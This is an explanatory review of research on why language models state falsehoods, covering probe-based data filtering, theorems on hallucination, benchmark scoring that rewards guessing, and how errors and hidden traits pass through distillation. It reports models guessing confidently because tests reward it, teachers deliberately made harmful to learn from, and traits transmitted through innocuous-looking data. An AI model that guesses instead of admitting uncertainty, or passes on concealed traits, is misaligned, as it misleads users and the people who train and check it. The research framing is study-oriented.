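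A model that answers by plausibility may still represent the truth internally, but a probe trained on obvious statements could be detecting either one. The results might also depend on which saved version of the model is probed. Herrmann and Levinstein left open how stable a belief must be over time, and hesitated to require stability while a model is still in training. Instability would be a practical problem for a filter that has to treat claims consistently, whether or not the signal counts as a belief.

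### Using a probe to filter training data

None of these experiments used a probe to select training data, but their results suggest what would happen. Suppose a corpus contains a million claims and 2% of them are false. A probe flags 90% of the false claims and 10% of the true ones, which is roughly what an AUC of 0.96 allows if both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width. Deleting everything flagged would remove 18,000 false claims and 98,000 true ones. The share of false claims would fall from 2% to about 0.2%, but a tenth of the true claims would be lost.

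That tenth would include a disproportionate share of claims that are surprising, badly spelled, translated, or about subjects missing from the probe's training examples. A three-way probe could help by setting aside claims the model has no information about, so that they are checked by a person or against a reference work instead of being discarded. Labeled examples from the same subject and the same kind of text would also help. A probe used to decide which claims somebody should check first could be worth having even at a much lower AUC.

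If the model has itself absorbed an error, the filter may keep the error and delete the corrections. Suppose that the model's truth signal follows the more frequent answer, as it did in Ravfogel and colleagues' artificial language. In the earlier example of a question with a 70/30 split between answers A and B, the filter would then delete the texts that disagree with A, whether they contain scattered mistakes or correct a popular misconception. In the second case, the next model would be trained only on the misconception. The probe's scores could look the same in both cases. Slocum and colleagues' probes, which usually classified planted claims as true, would also lead the filter to delete corrections.

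Such a filter would therefore work best on isolated errors and do least about consistent ones, the kind that Krestnikov's models didn't discount either.

A probe might do better on misconceptions that people have already identified, because the labels can then separate what is true from what is popular. The datasets that Haller and colleagues used include the misconceptions in TruthfulQA, and probes trained on its labels began well above chance. Some of that accuracy may come from the dataset's many "no" answers. The labelers also have to recognize the misconceptions, because if they share one, they will train the probe to classify it as true.

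## Why models trained on accurate text still state falsehoods

Some falsehoods that models state don't appear anywhere in their training data. In May 2025, researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of one of them, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. A mistake copied from the web would probably have produced the same date each time, so these answers look like guesses.

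Kalai and three colleagues explain such guesses by proving that certain errors arise even when the training text contains none. They expect contradictory or false text to raise the error rate further. Their theorem first appeared in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, and the journal version is *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

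### Generating text and classifying it

The proof compares writing a valid text with deciding whether a given text is valid. Any model that can write valid texts can be turned into a classifier, which calls a text valid if the model gives it a probability above some threshold. If this classifier makes many mistakes, the model must also generate many errors.

Take a finite set of plausible texts and sort it into valid texts, V, and errors, E. The training text follows a distribution p, which gives every error a probability of zero. For any model:

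err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that a text generated by the model is an error.
- err_iiv, where "iiv" stands for "is it valid", is the classifier's error rate on a test. Half of the test texts come from p, so they are valid, and the other half are random picks from E. The classifier accepts a text if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|.
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors.
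- δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the texts above the threshold and the total that p gives to the same texts.

The factor of two comes from how the test weights each text. An error that the model generates with probability above 1/|E| makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

The classifier can also reject valid texts. Suppose the texts below the threshold make up 20% of the training distribution, and so 10% of the test. A calibrated model must also generate such texts 20% of the time. Valid texts can account for only a little of this, because there are |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must be errors.

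Since pretraining favors calibration, δ tends to be small. The other correction is small when a question has many more wrong answers than right ones, but it cancels the whole bound for a yes-or-no question. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for multiple choice.

### The birthday example

Suppose a model is asked for people's birthdays. In 20% of the questions, the person's birthday never appeared in its training data, and the model always answers the rest correctly. Ignoring leap years, each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The data gives no reason to favor any date for the people whose birthdays are missing, so the best prediction gives each date a probability of 1/365.

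That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects the right date for every unknown person. These dates are 20% of the valid half of the test, which makes err_iiv 10%. Each question has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so the first correction is 2/364, or about 0.5 percentage points. The model is perfectly calibrated, so δ is zero and the bound is 2 × 10% − 0.5%, or about 19.5%. We can also count the errors directly: the model guesses on 20% of the questions and is right once in 365 guesses, so about 19.9% of its answers are wrong.

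A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates how often new statements will give birthdays missing from a corpus. It uses the singleton rate, the share of birthday statements that are the only mention of a person's birthday in the data. If 200 of 1,000 statements are singletons and we remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the remaining 999 no longer contain that person's birthday. A new statement from the same source is much like the one we removed, so about 20% of new statements should concern people whose birthdays are not in the data.

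Kalai and colleagues use this to prove that, with at least 99% probability over the random facts and training data:

err ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and N is the number of training examples. The third term allows for chance in the sample. With 100 million examples it is about 1.5 percentage points, so a singleton rate of 20% guarantees an error rate of at least about 18% in a calibrated model. With one million examples it is almost 12 points, and the guaranteed minimum falls to about 8%. The real error rate may well be closer to 20% in both cases. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate is at most about the singleton rate, so the bound can't be raised much in this setting.

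The singletons, birthdays that appear once in the training data, are used only to estimate how many birthdays are missing from it. The result does not mean that models get the singletons themselves wrong. It also assumes that people ask about each birthday as often as the training text mentions it. A user who asks only about celebrities should get far fewer wrong dates than one who asks about people from local obituaries.

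The problem remains even when the training data contains many "I don't know" responses, which the theorem counts as valid. A calibrated model declines to answer about as often as the writers of its training text did, and people who write about a birthday usually know the date.

### Facts without a pattern

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved the original version of this bound for models that generate text without being asked a question. It concerns what they call arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict. Their example is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. If half of such statements appear only once in the training data, a calibrated model should make up about half of those it generates. Larger corpora may not help much, because in many collections the share of items that appear exactly once stays roughly constant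 as the collection grows.

The theorem does not explain errors in arithmetic, which follows rules, or errors about capital cities, which appear in the data many times. It also does not explain why models invent references to books and articles. Kalai and Vempala point out that most publications appear repeatedly, in places such as authors' web pages and library indexes, so their singleton rate should be low. They suggest that the network may lack the capacity to store so many titles. If so, a model could avoid these errors by consulting a database, even one built entirely from its own training data.

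Other errors come from the way a model represents text. Asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The model processes the word as tokens, perhaps "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, spelled out the word and correctly counted one.

### Experiments with controlled singleton rates

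Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory on models whose training data they controlled. The simplest were bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. Miao and Kearns trained these on 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. They could set the singleton rate anywhere from 0% to 100% by varying how often records were repeated.

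The share of generated records that were false rose from about 0% to about 50% over this range. A perfectly calibrated model should have reached nearly 100%, but miscalibration rose with the singleton rate, and the bound allows fewer errors when miscalibration is higher. Miao and Kearns did not check the inequality itself because effect sizes varied too much between models, so their results support its direction better than its exact numbers.

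Miao and Kearns also fine-tuned four small language models from the T5 and GPT-2 families on invented biographies, with singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. Lower rates again led to fewer false details, and the models learned faster. The experiment also tested a more surprising prediction of the theory, that making a model less calibrated can make it hallucinate less. Near the end of training, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times, which made the smallest T5 model overconfident about them. Its hallucination rate fell by about 40%, while its accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same. Without the repetition, accuracy kept improving slowly but hallucination remained high.

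The method was less successful with GPT-2, whose architecture is closer to that of today's chatbots. Repeating examples late in training increased hallucination, and repeating them early reduced it by only 8% to 10%. Miao and Kearns warn that a model may also bring up the repeated facts too often, so some of the gain could come from less varied output. The study is also not fully independent of the theory, since Miao and Kearns thank Kalai and Vempala for discussions, and the listed reviewers have the same initials and institutions as them.

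### Why hallucination is not inevitable

The bound matters only if the model is calibrated. A system that combined a database of questions and answers with a calculator and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. But it would predict web text very badly, so its δ would be large and the theorem would permit an error rate of zero. By the same reasoning, post-training can reduce hallucination by making a model less calibrated. GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and much less closely afterward. Kalai and Vempala see this loss of calibration as the tradeoff for hallucinating less.

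A model can also look things up. When it summarizes a document, for example, the document contains the relevant facts, so there is no statistical reason for the model to invent others. Searching the web helps with many questions but not with those that no page answers. OpenAI therefore expects that accuracy will never reach 100%, but notes that a model can still avoid hallucinating by declining to answer.

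### Why post-training keeps the habit of guessing

Kalai and colleagues blame the persistence of guessing on the tests that developers use to compare models. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while saying "I don't know" earns zero, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure.

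Subtracting points for wrong answers can make guessing lower a model's expected score. If a right answer adds one point, a wrong answer subtracts L points, and the model has a probability c of being right, answering adds c − (1 − c) × L points on average. This is above zero only when c is greater than L/(1 + L).

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answering pays above | Average score at 10% confidence | At 60% | At 80% |
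|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 75% | −2.60 | −0.60 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 90% | −8.00 | −3.00 | −1.00 |

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for declining to answer. The tenth, WildBench, gives a little credit, but its grading guide may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues also compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, but its accuracy was slightly lower, so a leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy would place it below o4-mini.

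This shows that common scores favor guessing, but not how much of the guessing in deployed models results from them. Developers don't necessarily train on the benchmarks they report, and Kalai and colleagues did not train models under different scoring rules. A benchmark affects training more directly when it also supplies the reward for reinforcement learning. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) gives the example of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A response earns a reward only if it contains the right number, so training never favors declining to answer. The paper argues that this explains a finding by Yin, in which training on GSM8K led to hallucinations in tasks that involve software tools. Guessing raises the expected reward on multiple-choice questions even if the model knows nothing, and on open questions whenever the model has some chance of hitting the answer.

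Kalai and colleagues want developers to keep the existing benchmarks but state the scoring rule in each question, for instance that a wrong answer loses three points. They call this an open rubric. They argue that a separate hallucination test would have little influence as long as the main leaderboards still reward guessing. Without a stated rule, a model also has no information about whether the user would prefer a guess to no answer. A user might want a guess at what an acronym means, but not at the load limit of an elevator.

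### How well models recognize what they don't know

Penalties can only help if a model can distinguish what it has learned from what it is guessing. Kalai and Vempala cite several studies that found some of this ability, including a 2022 study by Kadavath and colleagues and Azaria and Mitchell's work on internal activations. This fits the theory, because a model that gives each of 365 dates the same probability in a sense represents its uncertainty about the birthday. But software then picks one date, and the resulting sentence looks the same as if the model had given that date all the probability.

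Asking a model the same question again can recover some of the lost information, as when DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates. A method called semantic entropy groups a model's answers by meaning and measures how much they vary. According to *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), it targets arbitrary errors. A popular misconception is not arbitrary, and a model may repeat it every time, so a consistency check would miss it.

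How a question is phrased also affects whether a model admits ignorance. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests models on concepts that don't exist. The models hallucinated in 16.2% of cases when asked whether such a concept exists, but in 33.4% when asked what it means, so they evidently don't always use their ability to recognize invented concepts. Overall hallucination rates ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3. The models that most often declined to answer about invented concepts also tended to decline more often on real ones, so a low hallucination rate may partly reflect general caution.

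### Error and abstention rates in recent models

Kalai and colleagues report SimpleQA scores for frontier models, from which we can calculate how often each model was right, was wrong or declined to answer. The models date from 2025, and all have newer successors. The last three columns show the results with an added check, in which the model answered twice and declined if its answers disagreed.

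| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right with check | Wrong with check | Declined with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% | 46% |

Many of the questions are obscure, such as the years in which Santa Anna was vice president of Mexico, so these rates are weak evidence of how often ordinary conversations contain errors. The researchers used default settings and did not adjust for cost, so the table isn't a careful ranking of the models. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* notes that tests that look for an exact match can also mark a correct answer wrong because the list of accepted answers is incomplete.

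The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and one third of Claude's. It also removed some right answers, so all four models lost accuracy, and a developer judging by accuracy alone would reject it. The models still gave wrong answers to 9% to 20% of the questions, mostly where the model had judged two wrong answers consistent.

Kalai and colleagues then told the models how each question would be scored. With no penalty and an instruction to guess, Claude's accuracy rose from 37% to 46%. If its other answers stayed the same, it guessed right on roughly a quarter of the questions it had previously declined, so declining them had been reasonable. The models declined more often as the stated penalty grew, but not often enough. Without the consistency check, all four had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, and would have done better by never answering.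 At a penalty of 3, a negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right, even though under the stated rule answering would raise the expected score only if the model was more than 75% confident. With the rule stated, adding the check raised every model's score at every penalty, including zero, where the check selected the better of the two answers instead of declining.

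More recent figures come from AA-Omniscience, a factual benchmark run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. For models from spring 2026, the website Live in the Future lists hallucination rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. These rates seem to be the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't answer correctly. They can't be shares of all answers, because the same table lists 57% accuracy for GPT-5.5. The same calculation gives SimpleQA rates of about 97% for Gemini 3 Pro, 86% for GPT-5 and 48% for Claude Opus 4.5. The benchmarks use different questions, so comparing them can't show whether newer models guess less, but both show large differences between developers.

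The evidence on the models of late 2026 is mixed. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*, from September, calls the factuality of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, state of the art. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a hallucination test based on cases that users had flagged. Such cases help find weaknesses, but the error rate on them would be a poor guide to the rate in typical use. In November, the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园 reported in *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026) that developers who tried Astra's successor, GPT-6.2, complained of more hallucinations. A model can improve on factual benchmarks and still guess whenever it doesn't know. On SimpleQA, Gemini 3 Pro gave the fewest wrong answers of the four models but also declined to answer least often.

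## How one model's errors pass to a model trained on its output

When a model makes up a birthday, only one answer is wrong, but if a developer puts that answer into training data, another model may learn the date as fact. This depends partly on the distillation method, since some methods copy a teacher's mistakes quickly and others copy hardly any in a short training run.

### How a student learns from a teacher

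In the simplest method, the teacher model generates answers and a developer trains the student model on that text with the ordinary next-token loss. This works with any teacher whose output the developer can collect. The text contains only the tokens that the teacher's software picked, so the student can't distinguish a date the teacher guessed from one it had learned.

A student can also learn from soft labels, the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token. These preserve the teacher's uncertainty, but the developer needs access to the probabilities as well as the teacher's text.

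In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers and the teacher grades every token. This corrects the student in situations it gets into, which the teacher's text may never contain. Several recent post-training recipes use a version in which a token's grade is how much more likely the token is under the teacher than under the student.

The last two methods need a measure of how far apart the two models' predictions are. The usual choice is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which gives different results depending on which model comes first. If T(v) and S(v) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token v, then

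forward KL = Σ T(v) × log₂(T(v) / S(v))

reverse KL = Σ S(v) × log₂(S(v) / T(v))

where each sum runs over all possible tokens. Forward KL weights each disagreement by the teacher's probability, so it is large when the student neglects something the teacher often writes. Reverse KL weights it by the student's probability, so it is large when the student often writes something the teacher finds unlikely. Suppose a teacher makes some error 20% of the time and the student makes it 0.1% of the time. The forward KL is then 1.27 bits and the reverse KL is 0.31 bits. Both reach zero only when the student makes the error exactly as often as the teacher. Training on finished text that the teacher has sampled amounts, on average, to using forward KL, because the tokens turn up in proportion to the teacher's probabilities.

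### Teachers with a planted error

In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested which of these methods passes on a known mistake. Models had to score eight products or product reviews and return the scores as a list in JSON, a standard data format. The researchers fine-tuned teachers on data in which a fifth of the lists stopped after the seventh item. The teachers then made this error in 19% to 22% of their outputs. Before distillation, the students made it at most once in 808 samples.

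Each student then trained for 42 steps of 128 prompts. In both on-policy versions, the student wrote the lists and the teacher supplied the correction. The two versions differed only in the direction of the KL divergence. The last column gives a separate comparison in which students trained for 71 steps on lists the teacher wrote. All increases are in percentage points.

| Student | Teacher's error rate | Increase with reverse KL | Increase with forward KL | Increase with finished text |
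|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 19.4% | under 0.05 | 13.4 | 19.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 21.8% | 0 | 19.6 | 19.2 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 22.0% | under 0.05 | 19.7 | 20.5 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 22.0% | 0 | 16.4 | 23.2 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 22.0% | −0.1 | 14.8 | 22.6 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 20.8% | 0 | 23.4 | 20.0 |

A second type of error, in which the teacher repeated an item's ID, showed the same contrast in both model families tested. Raising the teacher's error rate to 78% didn't make training with reverse KL more likely to pass on the early ending either.

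*Distillation Traps and Guards* (Zhan, Jing and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual explanation of how forward and reverse KL differ. A small student can't match its teacher everywhere. Forward KL pushes it to cover everything the teacher might write, while reverse KL lets it concentrate on the teacher's most common answers. This can't be the whole explanation here, because these students were able to match the teacher's error rate, and both measures are lowest when they do. Li and colleagues argue that the two differ in speed.

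Take a point in the text where the only choices are the error and the correct continuation. The student gives the error probability p and the teacher gives it probability q. In a simplified model of training, the log-odds of the student making the error, logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), rise at a rate proportional to

forward KL: 2(q − p)

reverse KL: 2p(1 − p) × (logit(q) − logit(p))

The factor p in the second formula makes learning very slow when the student hardly ever makes the error. With q = 0.2 and p = 0.0007, the forward rate is about 0.4 and the reverse rate is about 0.008, about fifty times smaller. The formulas correctly predicted which method would pass on the error and what error rate an affected student would eventually reach, but their predictions of how long this would take were poor.

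An intervention supports this more directly. At the point where the list could end early, the researchers scaled up the reverse-KL updates to the size of the forward-KL updates. They did not change the direction of those updates or any updates elsewhere. The Qwen3 and Llama students then learned the error. Shrinking the forward-KL updates at the same point roughly halved the transfer in Qwen3 and stopped it in Llama.

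### A delay, and an error that tests can miss

A student that learns slowly may still pick up its teacher's error with longer training. When reverse KL training was extended from 42 steps to 210, three of eight Qwen3 runs picked up the error at the teacher's full rate, while the other five stayed near zero. A student that already made the error in 0.11% of its samples reached at least half the teacher's rate within 42 steps, but one that made it in 0.05% did not. The threshold was somewhat different for another model.

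An error can also spread along with a useful correction. Li and colleagues built a Qwen3 student that often continued past the end of the list but never stopped early. Training it with reverse KL on a teacher with a planted error fixed the overrun but raised the rate of early endings by 9 points, apparently because both decisions depend on the same parameters. A teacher without the planted error fixed the overrun just as well and caused almost no early endings.

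Greedy decoding can hide inherited errors, because it never picks an error with a 20% probability when the correct continuation has the other 80%. The affected Qwen3 students looked nearly perfect under greedy decoding, but made the error about as often as the teacher when sampled. Greedy decoding did show some of the damage in the Llama and Olmo students. The researchers therefore recommend sampling several outputs per prompt, and measuring before distillation how often the student already makes each of the teacher's errors.

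Most of these errors were in format, and false statements may be passed on differently. The error closest to a false statement was a wrong value in a database query, where the teacher sometimes asked for two results instead of one. The query still ran but gave the wrong answer. Students trained with forward KL made this error at the teacher's rate of about 13% by step 84, while those trained with reverse KL had not picked it up even by step 210. This error, too, was a single token. When the planted error was a made-up product ID ten tokens long, students trained with forward KL stopped using the real ID in 12% of samples but never wrote the teacher's invented one. Many false facts also take several tokens to state, so students might stop giving the true fact without learning the teacher's false one, at least in short on-policy runs. Students trained on the teacher's finished text are more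 likely to learn the false statement because that text contains all of it.

Reverse KL seems to be slow to pass on unfamiliar facts for the same reason it is slow to pass on unfamiliar errors, so it doesn't favor truth either. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) examines a student that had to look up numbers it could only have learned from its teacher. After training with reverse KL, the student followed the teacher's step-by-step format without a mistake but got most of the numbers wrong, such as giving 0135 instead of 8135. Training with forward KL from the same teacher produced the right numbers.

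### Do students copy mistakes more than knowledge?

A student model may resemble its teacher because it learned from the teacher, or just because the two trained on similar data. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2026) used two control groups to separate these possibilities. One trained without a teacher, and the other with a fake teacher that gave every answer the same probability. The researchers then measured how much distillation increased agreement with the teacher's right and wrong predictions, compared with the better control.

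In small language models that predict the next character of Shakespeare, distillation raised the student's agreement with the teacher's wrong predictions by up to 10 points, and with its right ones by just over 2. Wider students agreed more with both, but agreement on the wrong predictions rose faster. In image recognition, distillation often had little effect on agreement unless the teacher still made many errors on its own training data.

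Part of this imbalance probably arises because two models that are both right must agree, so a student trained without the teacher already shares most of the teacher's correct predictions. Wrong predictions can differ, so agreement on them has more room to rise. The Shakespeare students also became slightly more accurate, from 57.4% without a teacher to 58.1% with the heaviest use of one. A wrong prediction here is any character other than the one Shakespeare wrote, so the experiment shows that students copy a teacher's particular mistakes but provides little evidence about false beliefs.

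Machine translation is a more realistic case in which training on another model's output both helps and harms. In *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation* (Dankers and Raunak, 2025), large teacher models learned from 12 to 48 million sentence pairs and then translated the source sentences again. Smaller student models trained on the teachers' translations, and baseline models of the same size as the students trained on the original translations.

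The students translated better overall than the baselines, but they also produced 31% more outputs that kept repeating a phrase, such as "in der Regel in der Regel". Machine translation researchers call these outputs hallucinations, although they are breakdowns rather than plausible falsehoods. The increase varied widely between language pairs, and Polish to English had none. The students also completed a memorized translation after seeing three quarters of the source sentence or less 57% more often than the baselines. One student added the website name AmarillasLatinas.net to a translation after that name had been cut from the source. The students memorized more of the original translations in this way than the baselines did, even though they had seen only about 18% of them, the ones their teachers reproduced exactly.

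On badly matched sentence pairs, however, the students' translations scored higher than those of the baselines and the teachers. A mismatched translation is usually an isolated error, and the teacher tends to replace it with something more sensible in the student's training data. The student then improves on the teacher's version. Krestnikov's models similarly discounted scattered errors but not consistent ones. Dankers and Raunak reduced the harm by briefly fine-tuning the teacher on sentences that it already translated confidently and almost exactly as in the corpus. The students of these teachers produced 59% fewer repetitive outputs, while the same amount of fine-tuning on random sentences didn't help.

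Better results can hide factual mistakes in larger language models too. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) checked a medical model's reasoning steps before and after it learned to imitate a stronger teacher's reasoning. After the training, the model gave more correct final answers but made more factual errors in its reasoning, even in cases it answered correctly both times. A developer who scores only the final answers would miss the decline, and anyone who reuses the reasoning as training text would pass the errors on.

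The student's size also matters. *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization* (2026) trained students on summaries of court opinions by two teachers. Students of every size then left out fewer important points, but factual errors increased in the smallest student, with 0.6 billion parameters, and fell only in larger ones. The smallest model may have learned what a full summary looks like before it could get the contents right.

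### Inherited confidence

A student model may also show less uncertainty than its teacher. In *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, Cui and Pei (2026) trained the small model DistilGPT2 on GPT-2's answers to biomedical questions, using one sampled answer per question. The students' answers varied less than the teacher's because each student was trained on only one of the answers the teacher might have given. Using three answers per question moved the students' responses slightly closer to the reference answers. In another test, however, with fixed teacher answers and identical starting parameters, the students' answers varied about as much as the teacher's.

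In the birthday example, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates, which showed that it was guessing. A student trained on one of those dates, repeated often enough, could give the same date every time. A consistency check that catches the teacher's error would then miss the student's. Nobody seems to have run this exact experiment.

Zhan and colleagues suspect that distillation also passes on the habit of guessing. They cite Kalai and colleagues' argument that post-training rewards guesses, and propose that students inherit the resulting overconfidence. Their evidence is indirect because it comes from students of "undistillable" teachers, which the researchers had fine-tuned to be bad to learn from while staying accurate. One such teacher answered 79% of a set of commonsense questions correctly, but distillation from it cut its student's score from 69% to 28%. Many of the failed answers were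 fluent but wrong. These results show that distillation from an accurate teacher can badly damage a student, but the cases are too unusual to show what ordinary distillation does to confidence.

Their measurements on ordinary teachers show more about how errors get through. For each prompt, they checked whether the teacher's grades favored the student's attempts that ended in right answers or those that ended in wrong ones. The teacher favored the wrong attempts on 22% to 66% of prompts, depending on the models and the subject. Larger teachers were only slightly better. The grades measure how plausible the teacher rates each token, so a well-written wrong argument can get a better grade than a clumsy right one.

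There is also evidence that distillation can reduce false statements. In *Smoothing Out Hallucinations*, Nguyen, He and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary training causes overconfidence by treating one next token as right and all others as wrong. They fine-tuned students on human-written instructions and answers, adding a larger teacher's soft labels to the usual loss. On a set of BBC news articles, the share of summaries that agreed with the article rose from 73.8% to 76.2% for Llama 2 7B, and by less than two points for two newer models. A second measure of agreement fell from 91.2% to 89.7% for Llama 2, and these changes are not much larger than the variation between runs. The test also compares each summary with an article the model was given, so it can't show whether the student knows more true facts. The result still fits with Cui and Pei's, because soft labels contain the uncertainty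 that a single sampled answer leaves out.

### When a student can beat its teachers

A student doesn't have to be as wrong as the models that taught it. Suppose three teachers answer two-option questions and each is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others. Their majority is wrong only if at least two of them fail together:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

A student that learns from all three and always gives the most common answer would therefore be wrong 10.4% of the time, about half as often as each teacher. If the teachers all get the same questions wrong, the student is also wrong 20% of the time.

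Real cases lie in between. If all three teachers get the same 10% of questions wrong, and independent errors on the rest bring each teacher's error rate to 20%, the majority is wrong about 13% of the time. Adding more teachers would bring this closer to 10% but never below it.

In the chess experiments in *Transcendence* (2024), networks learned to predict the next move in games between human players below a certain rating. The networks could play better than any of those players, but only when sampling at a low temperature, which in effect took a vote among the moves the players might have made. The paper also proves that a model can outperform a single teacher if the teacher's mistakes are uniformly random, because the correct answer is then still more common than any single error.

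Language models are worse teachers for this purpose than a crowd of chess players, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. The most extreme pair was a model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection between them. Both were wrong on about 22% of the questions, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those.

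*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) measured how shared errors affect a majority vote. When models failed a multiple-choice question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. Some agreement is inevitable when there are few options, and weaker models lowered the vote's accuracy. But a model trained on all 15 could not identify which one to follow from their answers alone.

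### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A careful enough reader could have removed the errors described so far, because they were visible in the teacher's output. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a teacher can also pass on traits that a reader couldn't find and remove. According to *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), they told a teacher to prefer a certain animal, such as owls, and had it write text unrelated to animals, such as sequences of numbers. A student fine-tuned on the numbers came to prefer owls too. Cloud and colleagues called this effect subliminal learning.

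The preference passed to the student when teacher and student came from the same starting model, but the original experiments found no transfer between models that started from different random parameters. Cloud and colleagues argue that the preference is a small change to the teacher's parameters, which also slightly alters the numbers the teacher writes. When a student with the same starting parameters learns to write those numbers, gradient descent moves its parameters in a similar direction, so it picks up the preference too. A student with different starting parameters would need a different change to learn the same numbers. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports earlier work that traced most of the effect to a few tokens, at the points where teachers with different preferences would have written different numbers.

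Researchers still disagree about whether the teacher and student must have a shared start. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, from August 2026, argues that they must. Two months later, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer without one, though it was weaker. They used versions of Pythia with 160 million parameters that differed in their starting parameters, the order of their training data, or both. They measured each student's preference as the probability it gave to the animal's name in answer to a suitable prompt, and compared this with the probability given by students whose teachers had no preference.

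| Shared by teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting parameters only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Transfer can therefore occur in these small models without a shared starting point, but it is usually slight. Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones, keeping each number's overall frequency the same. In Pythia, this preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer, so much of the signal lay in those frequencies. In the larger OLMo models, it preserved only 5% to 36%. A filter that looks for suspicious content would find nothing in either case.

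On-policy distillation with reverse KL also passed on the preference, though it hardly passed on the planted list error. Li and colleagues suggest that hidden traits may depend on choices the student makes often, which it learns quickly under reverse KL, whereas the error they planted depended on one rare choice.

None of these experiments planted a false fact. An animal preference is a broad tendency, and the student may only have become more likely to mention owls. A specific wrong date or drug dose would probably be harder to transmit through numbers. But developers often train a student from the same base model as its teacher, and the student may then pick up the teacher's tendencies even if every false sentence is removed from the teacher's text.

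## What repeated training on model output does to a distribution

If a student model writes the training text for another model, its errors can pass to that model, which may add its own. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature*, brought this cycle to wide attention. It defines model collapse as a degenerative process in which generated data pollute the next generation's training set, so that later models represent reality inaccurately. In early collapse, a model loses information about the rare cases in the tails of the distribution. In late collapse, the model's distribution bears little resemblance to the original and often has much less variance.

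### Three sources of error

Shumailov and colleagues name three sources of error in this training loop.

The main source of error is finite sampling. A finite dataset misses some rare cases by chance, so the next model trained on it can't learn them. This error would vanish if every dataset were infinitely large.

The second source of error is that the model may be too simple for the data. If the data have two peaks and the model is a single bell curve, it will put probability in the gap between the peaks, where no real data lie. On its own, this error does damage only in the first generation, because the next bell curve can copy the first one exactly.

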